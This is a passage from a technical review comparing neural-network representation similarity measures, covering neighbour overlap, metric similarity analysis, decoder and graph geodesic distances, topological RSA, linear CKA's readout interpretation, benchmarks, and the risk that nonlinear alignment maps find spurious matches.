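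Neighbour lists also contain little information about how distant parts of a representation are arranged. If 1,000 inputs lie evenly around a ring in one network and along an open line in the other, only the inputs near the two ends of the line have different neighbours, and the overlap with k = 10 is 0.997. Similarly, if photographs of cats, dogs and lorries form three distant clusters, moving the cats from closer to the dogs to closer to the lorries leaves every neighbour list unchanged, as long as the clusters stay apart and k is smaller than each cluster. Linear CKA between the original and changed representations would fall below 1.

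## Comparing distances along the manifold

Neighbour lists record which inputs are close together but not how far apart they are. Distances along the manifold describe more of its geometry and stay the same when the manifold bends without stretching. Researchers can calculate these distances from the network's function, a decoder that turns activations into outputs, or a graph that links neighbouring activation vectors.

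Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino use the network's function. Their method, metric similarity analysis (MSA), compares how two networks stretch the same small steps between inputs.

### The pullback metric

Suppose m coordinates, such as the angle and height of a camera, describe the inputs. The network up to the layer of interest then maps each setting p of the coordinates to an activation vector with n entries. The Jacobian J(p) of this map is the n × m matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which unit i's activation changes with coordinate j at p.

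A very small step v in the coordinates moves the activation vector by Jv. The squared length of this movement is

|Jv|² = vᵀJᵀJv = vᵀGv, where G = JᵀJ.

The matrix G is the pullback metric, which assigns each small step between inputs the length of the step it causes in activation space. Each diagonal entry is the square of the factor by which the network stretches steps in one coordinate. Each off-diagonal entry is zero when steps in its two coordinates cause movements at right angles.

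The flat strip and the cylinder have different Jacobians but the same G = JᵀJ, which is the diagonal matrix diag(π², 1) at every point. Rotating the activations by a matrix Q doesn't change G either, because (QJ)ᵀ(QJ) = JᵀQᵀQJ = JᵀJ. G is m × m however many units the layer has, so researchers can compare layers of different widths directly.

### From two matrices to a score

Let G and G′ be the pullback metrics of two networks at the same input. For any small step v, the ratio of the squared lengths in the two networks is vᵀGv / vᵀG′v. The largest and smallest values of this ratio are generalised eigenvalues, numbers λ for which some direction v satisfies

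Gv = λG′v.

If λ₁ is the largest and λₘ the smallest, the spectral ratio distance is

d = 1 − √(λₘ/λ₁).

If G = diag(4, 1) and G′ is the identity matrix, the equation gives λ = 4 for the first coordinate and λ = 1 for the second, so d = 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5. The first network turns a tiny circle of inputs into an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, while the second leaves it a circle. If the second network instead stretches the second coordinate by a factor of two, so that G′ = diag(1, 4), the eigenvalues are 4 and 1/4 and the distance rises to 0.75.

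MSA averages d over the manifold, giving more weight to regions that contain more inputs. The result lies between 0 and 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity. Changing the input coordinates does not affect the result. If C is the Jacobian of the change, G and G′ become CᵀGC and CᵀG′C, and the eigenvalues stay the same.

In practice, a researcher chooses points on a grid or at random, calculates both Jacobians at each point, solves the eigenvalue equation and averages the distances. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino report that this took about as long as computing other similarity measures.

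The strip and the cylinder have an MSA similarity of 1. The flat and rippled sheets, whose linear CKA was 0.999996, have an MSA similarity of only about 0.38, because the ripple stretches steps in one direction by up to a factor of five. In these two examples, MSA corrects both kinds of error that linear measures make.

### Rich and lazy networks

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino first tested MSA on networks that learn the same task in different ways. The task was to classify points in a square by which sector of a circle they lay in. The points were placed in a 100-dimensional space, and the network had one hidden layer of 500 units. Networks that start from small weights learn features suited to the task, which is called rich learning. Large starting weights lead to lazy learning, in which the hidden layer stays close to its random initial state and most of the learning happens in the output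 weights.

Procrustes similarity between rich and lazy networks was nearly perfect, but their MSA similarity was low compared with that between networks of the same type trained from different seeds. The largest differences were near class boundaries, where the rich networks had stretched the manifold. The rich networks had also gathered points around the centre of each class, while the lazy networks kept the irregular geometry of their random starting weights.

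The researchers then varied the seed, the number of classes and the learning regime in turn. MSA similarity fell in roughly even steps as the networks had less in common. Most of the other measures gave only slightly lower scores to pairs of rich and lazy networks.

However, Procrustes, RSA and Gaussian-kernel CKA ranked these comparisons in the same order as MSA. Only CCA and linear regression gave a different order, with rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.80. Procrustes scores therefore did reflect the difference between rich and lazy networks, but over a narrower range. A small drop in a score can still be informative if scores vary even less between repeated training runs, so this experiment is better evidence that MSA makes such differences easy to see than that other measures miss them.

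The analysis also covered the whole square, although the networks were trained only on points inside a circle that touches its sides. The corners outside the circle make up about 21% of the square's area, so part of each score reflects how the networks treat inputs from outside the training region.

### Memory and diffusion models

The second experiment compared two kinds of network that process sequences, a recurrent network and a state-space model. The recurrent network fed its activations back into itself through a nonlinearity at every step. The state-space model had two blocks with linear internal dynamics and a nonlinearity between them. Both had to remember two angles, presented one after the other, and reproduce them after a delay. The input manifold was a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, because two angles locate a point on it.

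The researchers first compared each trained model with itself at different times. The recurrent network's geometry stayed much the same throughout the delay, while the state-space model's geometry changed. The researchers suggest this is because linear dynamics cannot hold a whole torus of stable states, so the state-space model may store the angles in activity that keeps rotating and shearing.

They then treated time as a third coordinate, so G also recorded how fast the activations were changing. MSA grouped models of the same architecture together and separated trained models from untrained ones. RSA found a trained recurrent network equally similar to a trained state-space model and an untrained one. Dynamical similarity analysis, which compares the rules by which activity evolves, found that untrained recurrent networks were most similar to trained state-space models.

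The third experiment used Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image diffusion model. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino blended the embeddings of four prompts in varying proportions to make a two-dimensional manifold. Each point on it corresponds to a probability distribution over images rather than a single activation vector. They therefore replaced G with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the probabilities change as the prompt changes.

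They varied the guidance level, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the image, from 1 (no added guidance) to 8.5. The geometry changed systematically with guidance. They did not test whether another measure would show the same trend, and they describe the diffusion experiments mainly as a demonstration that MSA can handle large models.

In both the rich–lazy and the memory experiments, MSA succeeded if it recovered differences that the researchers had built in, such as architecture or training. This is a reasonable first test, but sorting networks by architecture does not show that they compute differently. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino leave open how intrinsic geometry relates to a network's outputs.

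### What a perfect score can hide

If one network's activations spread out around an input so that every small step becomes Ω times as long, G is multiplied by Ω² at that point. All the eigenvalues grow by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. Since MSA calculates d separately at each point, Ω can vary between inputs without affecting the score.

This makes MSA useless for curves, as Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino acknowledge. On a curve, G is a single number, so its only eigenvalue is both the largest and the smallest, and the distance is always 0. The two angle codes get a perfect MSA similarity of 1, but so does any other pair of codes for an angle, including a pair in which one code squeezes half of all headings into a tiny arc. MSA therefore cannot compare several of the best examples of curved representations between networks, because they are curves. These include the head-direction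 ring in mice and the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

On surfaces, MSA cannot detect a difference if the map from one surface to the other preserves angles. The Mercator projection is such a map. It shows Greenland about as large as Africa, which is really fourteen times the size, but keeps the angles at which lines cross. With longitude and latitude θ as coordinates, the pullback metrics are

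globe of radius 1: diag(cos²θ, 1)

Mercator map: diag(1, 1/cos²θ).

Both eigenvalues are cos²θ, so the distance is 0 everywhere except at the poles, which the map leaves out. Yet the globe and the flat map differ in their intrinsic geometry. MSA therefore compares only part of the intrinsic geometry, namely angles and the relative stretching of different directions at the same point. A network that magnified the area around a class boundary equally in all directions would get the same score as one that did not magnify it.

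Other matrix distances avoid this problem, such as the affine-invariant distance, √Σ(log λᵢ)², which is zero only when all the eigenvalues equal 1. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino note that MSA could use it, but the score would have no upper limit and would change if every activation doubled. Rescaling each network once beforehand would remove the effect of overall size. The two angle codes would still match, because each moves at a constant speed, but codes that place inputs at x and x³ would not.

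The spectral ratio also depends only on the largest and smallest eigenvalues. On a manifold with 18 coordinates, doubling the length of steps in one coordinate gives a distance of 0.5 from the original, and so does doubling it in seventeen.

MSA also has the problem of examining each small patch separately. The strip wound ten times around a cylinder still has a similarity of 1 with the flat strip, even though the winding maps different inputs to the same point.

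### What the method requires

MSA requires the function the network computes, because activations alone do not give the Jacobian. Neuroscientists would have to fit a model to their recordings before using MSA, which usually takes densely sampled data. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino point out that RSA and CKA, by contrast, work well with sparse samples.

MSA also needs a known input manifold, preferably with few dimensions. For photographs, the researchers suggest studying low-dimensional slices. They did this with ResNet18 by blending three ImageNet photographs in the compressed space of an autoencoder and decoding the blends into new images. They found that the geometry changed gradually from layer to layer, but this result describes only one triangle of blended images, and three other photographs could give a different score. Text is harder because a Jacobian requires arbitrarily small steps,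 and prompts differ by whole tokens. Researchers can blend embeddings, as in the diffusion experiment, but most blends do not correspond to any prompt.

Layers that discard information cause another difficulty. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that if the Jacobians are wrong by at most ε, the score is wrong by at most

(2ε/c)(s₁ + s₂).

Here c is a lower bound on how much each network stretches the most-stretched direction, and s₁ and s₂ are the two networks' average ratios of greatest to least stretch. If both networks stretch all directions equally, s₁ and s₂ are 1. If both compress one direction to a hundredth of another, the limit on the error is a hundred times as large. The late layers of an image classifier may well compress variation within a category this way. The definition does not cover a layer that removes a coordinate completely.

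### The link with narrow kernels

CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel also depends on the pullback metric. Take two inputs separated by a small step δ in the coordinates. The squared distances between their activation vectors are δᵀGδ in one network and δᵀG′δ in the other. Multiplying the two kernel entries, as CKA does, gives

exp(−δᵀḠδ/σ²), where Ḡ = (G + G′)/2

and σ is the bandwidth. Adding this up over all the inputs near one point gives the volume under a bell-shaped surface, which is proportional to 1/√det Ḡ. (The determinant, det, is the square of the factor by which small areas or volumes grow.) Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that as the bandwidth shrinks and the number of inputs grows,

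CKA ∝ ∫ 1/√det Ḡ,

where the integral runs over the manifold and the missing factor comes from CKA's usual normalisation. The inputs must become dense fast enough for each one to keep many neighbours within the bandwidth.

Averaging G and G′ loses information about direction. Suppose one network leaves a flat sheet unchanged and another doubles its length and halves its width. In this limit, CKA between them is 0.8, the same as if the second network had doubled both length and width. MSA similarity is 0.25 in the first case and 1 in the second. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino call such results paradoxical, but the second case is easy to correct, because doubling the bandwidth along with the activations brings CKA back to 1. Narrow-kernel CKA has an advantage over MSA in that it can compare curves, because it responds when a network magnifies some regions of the manifold more than others.

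### Distances measured through a decoder

A geodesic is the shortest path between two points that stays on the manifold. Its length is the sum of many small steps, each measured by the pullback metric. Comparing geodesic distances between distant inputs would therefore account for the local magnification that MSA leaves out.

Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025) use such distances to match inputs between networks in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*. They build on the relative representations of Moschella and colleagues, which describe each input by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of inputs called anchors. Both networks use the same anchors, so the lists of similarities are comparable even when the activation vectors are not. Yu and colleagues replace cosine similarity with a distance measured through a decoder, the part of a network that turns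 an internal representation into an output such as a reconstructed image.

The decoder method applies the pullback metric in the opposite direction from MSA. MSA measures how the layers before a representation stretch the inputs, while the decoder method measures how the layers after it turn small changes in activation into changes in output. Changes in activation that don't affect the decoder's output therefore have zero length under the decoder method.

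Finding the shortest path is slow, so Yu and colleagues draw a straight line between two activation vectors, decode a series of points along it and add up the distances between successive outputs. The total can't be less than the geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest path. They tested the approximation with simple autoencoders on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For path energy, a closely related quantity, they found a rank correlation of at least 0.99 between the straight-line and geodesic values.

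The approximation reintroduces some dependence on how a network bends the manifold. A true geodesic is the same path however a network arranges the manifold in activation space, but a straight line in one network's activation space generally corresponds to a curved path in another's, unless a linear map connects the two. Yu and colleagues warn that accuracy can fall where curvature is high, which they expect mostly far from the training data.

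To test the method, they trained pairs of autoencoders from different starting weights and tried to match 10,000 test images between them. The decoder distances gave near-perfect matches with few anchors on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, outperforming cosine similarity as well as linear maps and rotations fitted to the same anchors. Part of this success follows from the design, because two autoencoders that reconstruct images well have nearly the same outputs. Distances between their outputs should therefore agree even if their internal representations differ.

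They also joined the encoder of one autoencoder to the decoder of the other, using only five anchors. They matched the images by decoder distance and fitted a linear map to all the matched pairs, which gave almost perfect reconstructions. A linear map fitted to the five anchors alone gave poor reconstructions. For these autoencoders, a linear map was good enough to connect the two representations, and the difficulty was finding enough matching pairs to fit it. If the representations were curved, they must have been curved in much the same way.

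Image recognition models have no natural decoder, so the researchers trained small ones on top of four pretrained models. One type of decoder classified images, and the other learned to recognise each image individually. The table shows averages over all pairs of models. Retrieval is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Accuracy is the share of images classified correctly when a classifier built for one model was given another model's representations.

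| Images | Retrieval: cosine | Retrieval: class decoder | Retrieval: individual-image decoder | Accuracy: cosine | Accuracy: class decoder | Accuracy: individual-image decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
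| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

The results depend heavily on the decoder. With the class decoder, accuracy was higher than with cosine similarity on every dataset except ImageNet, but retrieval was worse on three of the five datasets. Distances computed with a class decoder are small between photographs of the same category, so those photographs are hard to tell apart. Decoder-based distances therefore show whether two representations agree on what the decoder was trained to extract, and a researcher has to decide in advance what that should be.

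### Distances through a graph, and topological RSA

Without a network function or decoder, researchers can still estimate geodesic distances by linking neighbouring activation vectors and measuring the shortest routes along the links. Gong and colleagues used this method to estimate intrinsic dimension. On a Swiss roll, the routes follow the sheet as long as every link is shorter than the gap between its layers. A single link across the gap creates a shortcut that changes many distances.

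Lin and Kriegeskorte use 40 points along a figure of eight to show how large this effect can be. In one version the curve crosses itself, and in another a slight displacement opens the crossing. The straight-line distances hardly differ between the versions, but the routes through the graph differ for a large share of the pairs, because a route can switch directly from one part of the curve to another at the crossing. This sensitivity helps detect a real crossing, but noise that closes a small gap would change the routes in the same way.

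Their main method, topological RSA, changes the distances before comparing them. For thresholds l and u, a distance d becomes

0 if d ≤ l,

(d − l)/(u − l) if d is between l and u,

1 if d ≥ u.

Lin and Kriegeskorte set the lower threshold l and the upper threshold u by rank. With l at the 40th percentile and u at the 65th, the closest 40% of pairs become 0, the farthest 35% become 1, and a pair at the 50th percentile becomes 0.4. If l is 0 and u is the maximum, all the ranks remain and the method is ordinary RSA. If the thresholds nearly coincide, the result records only which inputs are neighbours. They reason that noise dominates very small distances, while very large ones may vary between individuals without affecting what the system can distinguish.

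They tested this on fMRI recordings from 24 people who had viewed 62 images. The task was to identify which of eight brain regions a person's data came from by comparing it with each region's average across the other people. The best thresholds were the 40th and 65th percentiles, but many others did about as well. Settings that emphasised topology did not differ significantly from settings that kept more of the geometry, but settings that kept only differences among the closest pairs did worse.

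The results were similar when the task was to identify layers in ten copies of a convolutional network trained from different seeds. The two kinds of setting performed equally well with little noise, but keeping more of the geometry worked better with more noise. Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that topological RSA matches ordinary RSA at these tasks but does not beat it. The middle range of distances seems to contain most of what distinguishes one region or layer from another.

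Topological RSA can ignore bending if its upper threshold, u, is low enough. The two angle codes agree on the closest 15% of pairs, so when u is at or below the 15th percentile, their transformed distances are identical, as are the shortest routes built from them. The two codes would not match at the thresholds that worked best for brain regions. In the brain data, topology-sensitive settings performed worse when u was in the lowest third of distances, so thresholds low enough to ignore bending may also discard useful information.

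Topology also leaves out some differences that matter. An animal's neural responses to stripes at every orientation may form a closed loop. Brains often distinguish orientations near horizontal and vertical more finely, which stretches those parts of the loop but doesn't change its topology.

Graph distances depend more on the choice of inputs than straight-line distances do, because removing an input can remove a link from the shortest route between two others but doesn't change the straight-line distance between them. A comparison of two networks must therefore use the same inputs for both. Even then, a sparse set may leave gaps that the routes can only cross in a straight line.

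## Whether linear comparison is the right comparison

Measures based on neighbourhoods or on distances along the manifold can give a high score to two networks that bend the same manifold differently. This improves on a linear score only if the bending doesn't affect how the networks use their representations, and the argument for linear measures is that it often does.

### What the next layer can read

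A unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of activations, so it can directly use any information that such a sum can recover. If recovering an object's position takes products or squares of activations, the network needs more layers to extract it. Neuroscientists reason about brain areas in the same way when they test what a linear decoder can predict from recorded activity.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derived several common similarity measures from this idea. Take a target z, a list of N numbers with one for each input. A linear readout Xw tries to match the target using one weight for each unit. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that line the readout up with the target as well as possible, minus a penalty for large weights:

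maximise zᵀXw/N − (b/2)·|w|²,

where b sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is w = Xᵀz/(bN), so each unit's weight is proportional to its covariance with the target. The other network gets its own weights, v, for the same target. The two readouts are

Xw = XXᵀz/(bN) and Yv = YYᵀz/(bN).

Their dot product, zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz/(b²N²), is large when the readouts agree. A single target represents a single task, so the next step is to average over random targets whose values have variance 1 and are uncorrelated between inputs. The product zᵢzⱼ then averages 1 when i and j are the same input and 0 otherwise, which leaves

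⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩/(b²N²).

Linear CKA measures how well the two networks' best linear readouts agree, averaged over all possible targets. This average equals the numerator of linear CKA up to a constant factor. Dividing it by the square roots of the same average for each network compared with itself removes the constant and gives linear CKA exactly.

Which linear readout is best depends on the penalty. Suppose a layer places its inputs at (cos t, sin t, 2cos 2t, 2sin 2t) and the target is cos t + cos 2t. Ordinary regression would recover the target perfectly. With CKA's penalty and b = 1, the readout is ½cos t + 2cos 2t, which overweights cos 2t fourfold relative to cos t. Linear CKA favours high-variance directions because reading a quantity from a low-variance direction takes large weights, which the penalty discourages.

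Penalising the size of the readout instead of that of the weights gives the predictions of ordinary regression. For layers of equal width, the normalised average is then the mean squared CCA correlation. Penalising both gives measures between CCA and CKA. The choice between CCA and CKA therefore depends partly on whether to penalise large weights, which might make sense for a brain that has to build and maintain strong synapses.

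Procrustes distance does not fit the scheme exactly, but Harvey and colleagues proved that when it is small between two suitably normalised representations, their readouts must be close on average. Readouts can also be close on average when the Procrustes distance is large, if the difference between the representations spreads over many directions, so Procrustes is the stricter test.

### Why zero can be the right score

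The two angle codes, A at (cos t, sin t) and B at (cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t, sin 3t), have a linear CKA of 0 although each determines the other. Every weighted sum of A's coordinates is a wave with one cycle per turn, while every weighted sum of B's coordinates combines waves with two and three cycles. The dot product of the two readouts is therefore 0 for every target, not just on average. Judged by linear readouts, the score is correct, because a linear readout of B cannot even partly recover anything that a linear readout can extract from A.

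The difference would matter to the next layer. Suppose one of its units should respond only to headings within 90 degrees of north (t = 0). The unit can do this with code A using cos t alone, but no choice of weights and threshold works with code B. The average of B's points for 0, 60 and −60 degrees, counting 0 twice, is (¼, 0, 0, 0). The points for 180, 120 and −120 degrees have the same average if 180 is counted twice. The unit should respond to the first three headings and not to the other three, but no flat boundary can separate two groups with the same average.

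The readout interpretation also shows that a high linear score can miss differences on individual targets, because the score averages over all of them. The flat and rippled sheets have a linear CKA of almost 1, yet a linear readout can recover the ripple from only one of them. A researcher interested in a particular task can compare the two readouts on that task alone, and Harvey and colleagues suggest working with chosen sets of targets.

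The random targets are also unlike most real tasks, since they give unrelated values to two nearly identical photographs. Harvey and colleagues outline a version of the comparison in which similar inputs tend to have similar targets. This changes the weight of each target, but the angle codes still score as dissimilar because their readouts disagree on every target.

A harder objection is that networks can perform the same computation with differently shaped representations. Harvey and colleagues cite Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who found that recurrent networks with different architectures solved a task with similar dynamics but arranged their activations differently. Agreement between linear readouts is evidence about what information later layers can easily use, but it doesn't establish what they do with it.

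### Matching layers across training runs

The best-known practical evidence for linear CKA comes from a test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in every other copy and checked whether it was the corresponding layer. Random guessing would be right about one time in ten.

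| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without its normalisation | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Gaussian-kernel CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6% |
| Gaussian-kernel CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1% |
| Gaussian-kernel CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3% |

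Linear measures differ widely in their results, so linearity alone does not decide whether a measure passes. Variance weighting and normalisation matter at least as much. Layer width may also matter. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure did clearly better than chance, and mean squared CCA was among the best.

Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and Gaussian kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments. They set the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth as a fraction of the median distance between inputs. At 0.8, two inputs at the median distance have a kernel value of 0.46, so typical pairs still affect the score. At 0.2, the value is about 0.000004, so only unusually close pairs count, and accuracy at identifying layers was lowest. The agreement between the kernels is therefore mainly evidence that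 broad geometry is enough to identify a layer, and weaker evidence about whether the networks agree on close neighbours.

In another experiment, Kornblith and colleagues made the network eight times as deep by repeating layers, which lowered its accuracy. More than half of the layers were very similar to the last one under linear CKA. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each layer, and the classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The two results agree, as one would expect if linear CKA compares linear readouts.

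However, separately trained copies of a network can share only a small part of their representation. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, two networks had only about ten directions in common, the same as the number of categories in CIFAR-10.

The matching test does little to weaken the argument about curvature. A measure passes if the right layer scores higher than the others, so differences in curvature could lower every score without changing which layer scores highest. All ten networks also shared an architecture and a training set, so their representations may well have curved in similar ways. To show that curvature does no harm, a test would need networks known to encode the same quantity along differently shaped curves.

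### Newer benchmarks

Later benchmarks are more demanding. *ReSi* covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of its six tests use networks that differ only in their random seed, and check whether networks with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others check whether a measure can tell apart groups of networks that were trained differently. Some groups learned from partly random labels, some from inputs containing a shortcut to the answer, and some from inputs altered to make the networks more robust. The last test checks whether a measure rates nearby layers in a network as more similar than distant ones.

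No measure did well throughout. Across all the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbourhood measures did best for graphs, and Jaccard similarity did best for images. It divides the number of neighbours that two lists share by the number that appear on either. The order could also change between tests of a single architecture. For BERT models trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, Jaccard similarity scored 0.64 at detecting shortcuts and linear CKA scored 0.38, where 1 would mean perfect separation. At detecting random labels, CKA scored 0.59 and Jaccard similarity scored 0.35.

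The comparisons used the last hidden layer, except in the test of layer order. This layer is normally the input to a linear classifier, so linear measures should do best there. Jaccard similarity still did better on images, which counts against treating linear comparison as the default. However, the benchmark did not measure curvature, and a linear measure can also do worse because it gives too much weight to a few large directions.

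Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, tried to extend CKA beyond direct comparisons between pairs of inputs. They turned each layer's similarities into the probabilities of stepping from one input to another in a random walk, then compared where the walks ended after several steps. This made little difference on the *ReSi* tests. For ResNet18, the correlation with differences in accuracy was 0.38, compared with 0.36 for ordinary CKA. For BERT, it was −0.06 with both methods.

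This is weak evidence about curved representations, because the extra steps do not make linear CKA nonlinear. In Khandait and Gerken's construction, a walk of m steps raises the centred matrix XXᵀ to the power m, which gives even more weight to the largest principal components. With a linear kernel, the two angle codes would score 0 after any number of steps.

Combining several layers of each network had a larger effect. Khandait and Gerken multiplied the layers' random-walk matrices together before comparing networks. The correlation with differences in accuracy rose from −0.06 to 0.43 for BERT and from 0.48 to 0.58 for SmolLM2, a larger language model, but fell from 0.36 to 0.17 for ResNet18. On sentences with antonyms, one of Ding and colleagues' hardest tests of BERT models, the combined measure reached a rank correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.24 for Procrustes and 0.23 for CKA. They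 used different selections of layers for different tests, which may have improved the results. Even so, comparing one layer at a time seems to be as serious a limitation in these tests as looking only for linear matches.

### When any map is allowed

Allowing nonlinear maps would let a similarity measure detect curved correspondences that a linear measure misses, but the maps need some limit. Without one, any two layers that give each input a distinct representation would match, since a lookup table could convert one representation into the other. Requiring the map to be smooth and invertible is not enough, because in two or more dimensions such a map can move any set of N distinct points to any other such set. This would remain true if one network's inputs were shuffled, so a perfect match would not show that the networks treat any input alike.

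Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information as a similarity measure for a related reason. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one variable from another, and applying an invertible map to either variable doesn't change it. Some networks are invertible by design, so all their layers contain the same information about the input. Those layers would all be equally similar under mutual information, however much processing separates them.

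*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a much less obvious result about causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm first decides whether two names appear in a certain order and then uses that decision to choose an answer. A researcher looks for an invertible map, called an alignment map, that gathers the decision into a few coordinates. The researcher then replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, undoes the map and runs the rest of the network. The intervention succeeds if the network's answer changes as it would under the algorithm. The share of successes is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

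The theorem states that, for any algorithm and any network that satisfy five assumptions, some alignment map makes every such intervention succeed. The assumptions are:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can
- every layer gives different inputs different activation vectors
- in every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm
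- the network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. A sufficiently complicated map can treat each input separately because each has its own activation vector. It can also send each altered vector to a point that produces the answer the algorithm requires, because every output is reachable. The structure that the researcher hoped to find in the network then comes from the map.

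The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a nonlinear alignment map, the proposed algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights, even though these models could not do the task. It also matched the two smallest trained models well, although they had not learned the task either.

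Linear maps were more discriminating. In the largest model, their success rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training, while a sufficiently complex nonlinear map succeeded almost perfectly from the start. In a simpler task, deciding whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal, linear maps matched the algorithm much better in the early layers of a small network than in its third. Nonlinear maps did about equally well in all three, so the apparent evidence about where the computation happened disappeared.

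The nonlinear maps could not learn everything. In the simpler task, one proposed algorithm copied the first vector before computing the answer, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small. Accuracy was also low when they tested the language models on names that had not appeared in training. The perfect maps had fitted particular names instead of a general rule, so testing on new kinds of input can expose some false matches.

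The theorem compares networks with algorithms, but comparing two networks allows the same freedom. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear alignment maps can also find spurious pathways, by linking features that have no causal connection in the network so that together they behave like the variable the researcher was looking for. More expressive maps increased the risk. In one task, they could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But simple rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility, so avoiding all nonlinear maps also has a drawback.

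### Curved codes and restricted maps

Defenders of nonlinear comparison can reply that more than one layer follows the layer being compared. A single linear step cannot extract the heading from code B, but a few nonlinear layers can, by multiplying its coordinates together. If later layers do this, the two codes may have the same function in their networks, and the score of 0 would be misleading. Umar and Laio cite the linear-readout interpretation but still reject linear similarity measures for highly curved manifolds.

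There is little direct evidence that networks rely on nonlinear representations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes work by Róbert Csordás and colleagues, who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found clearly nonlinear representations, which they called "onions". Another group reported a nonlinear representation of the board in a model trained on Othello games, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later disputed this. According to the same paper, no one had found a pretrained large language model that used a nonlinear representation as a variable in its computation as of August 2025.

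The character-count curve published in 2026 for Claude 3.5 Haiku comes close, but a linear probe can read the count from it almost perfectly. If two models bent such a curve differently, linear measures could still score their similarity too low. These measures miss the correspondence between the angle codes entirely, but they would detect some of it here if the count was linearly readable from both models.

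The dilemma described by Sutter and colleagues also leaves options between linear maps and unrestricted ones. Neighbourhood measures need no fitted map, so a high score cannot come from a map that acts as a lookup table. Shuffling the inputs of one network reduces neighbour overlap to chance, whereas an unrestricted map would still fit perfectly. Perfect overlap requires each input to have the same k nearest neighbours in both networks, which rules out most nonlinear correspondences but allows bending. Comparing distances along the manifold is stricter, since it allows only maps that preserve those distances up to an overall scale.

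Even with these restrictions, a match may not reflect anything the networks have learned. Representations from two untrained networks can share neighbours, and much of their linear geometry, because both still resemble the input. Comparing the score with that of untrained networks is a useful check for both linear and nonlinear measures.

### Matching the measure to the question

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) describes choosing a measure as choosing which properties of a representation are arbitrary and which are fundamental. It compares language models by the nearest neighbours in their representations to show that the models share at least one property, without claiming that this is the correct measure. Four such properties are in common use, and the two artificial examples show how much the results can differ depending on which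 is chosen.

| Question | Suitable measures | Angle codes A and B | Flat and rippled sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a linear readout extract the same things from both? | Regression, CCA, Procrustes, linear CKA | No | Yes, except for the ripple |
| Are the same inputs close together? | Neighbour overlap, Information Imbalance | Yes, for the closest 15% | Often not |
| Are distances along the manifold the same? | Geodesic distances; MSA for angles and relative stretching | Yes, apart from scale | No |
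| Does each representation determine the other? | Intrinsic dimension correlation, flexible regression on held-out inputs | Yes | Yes |

Linear readouts are the relevant comparison for connecting the first half of one network to the second half of another through a linear layer. The most direct test is regression on held-out inputs, and the result can depend on which network is used to predict the other. CCA and CKA summarise many possible readouts but penalise the directions that vary least by different amounts. Document retrieval depends on nearest neighbours, so a linear score, whether high or low, may not show whether two models would retrieve the same documents for a search.

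Intrinsic geometry is suited to studying which differences between inputs a network magnifies, for example near the boundary between two categories. If the magnification may be equal in all directions, a researcher needs the distances themselves, because MSA misses this kind of magnification.

Shared information is the easiest standard to meet, especially for networks that receive the same photographs. Testing for it is more informative when the inputs differ, for example when one network receives photographs and the other only their captions, because neither network could then match the other just by preserving its own input.
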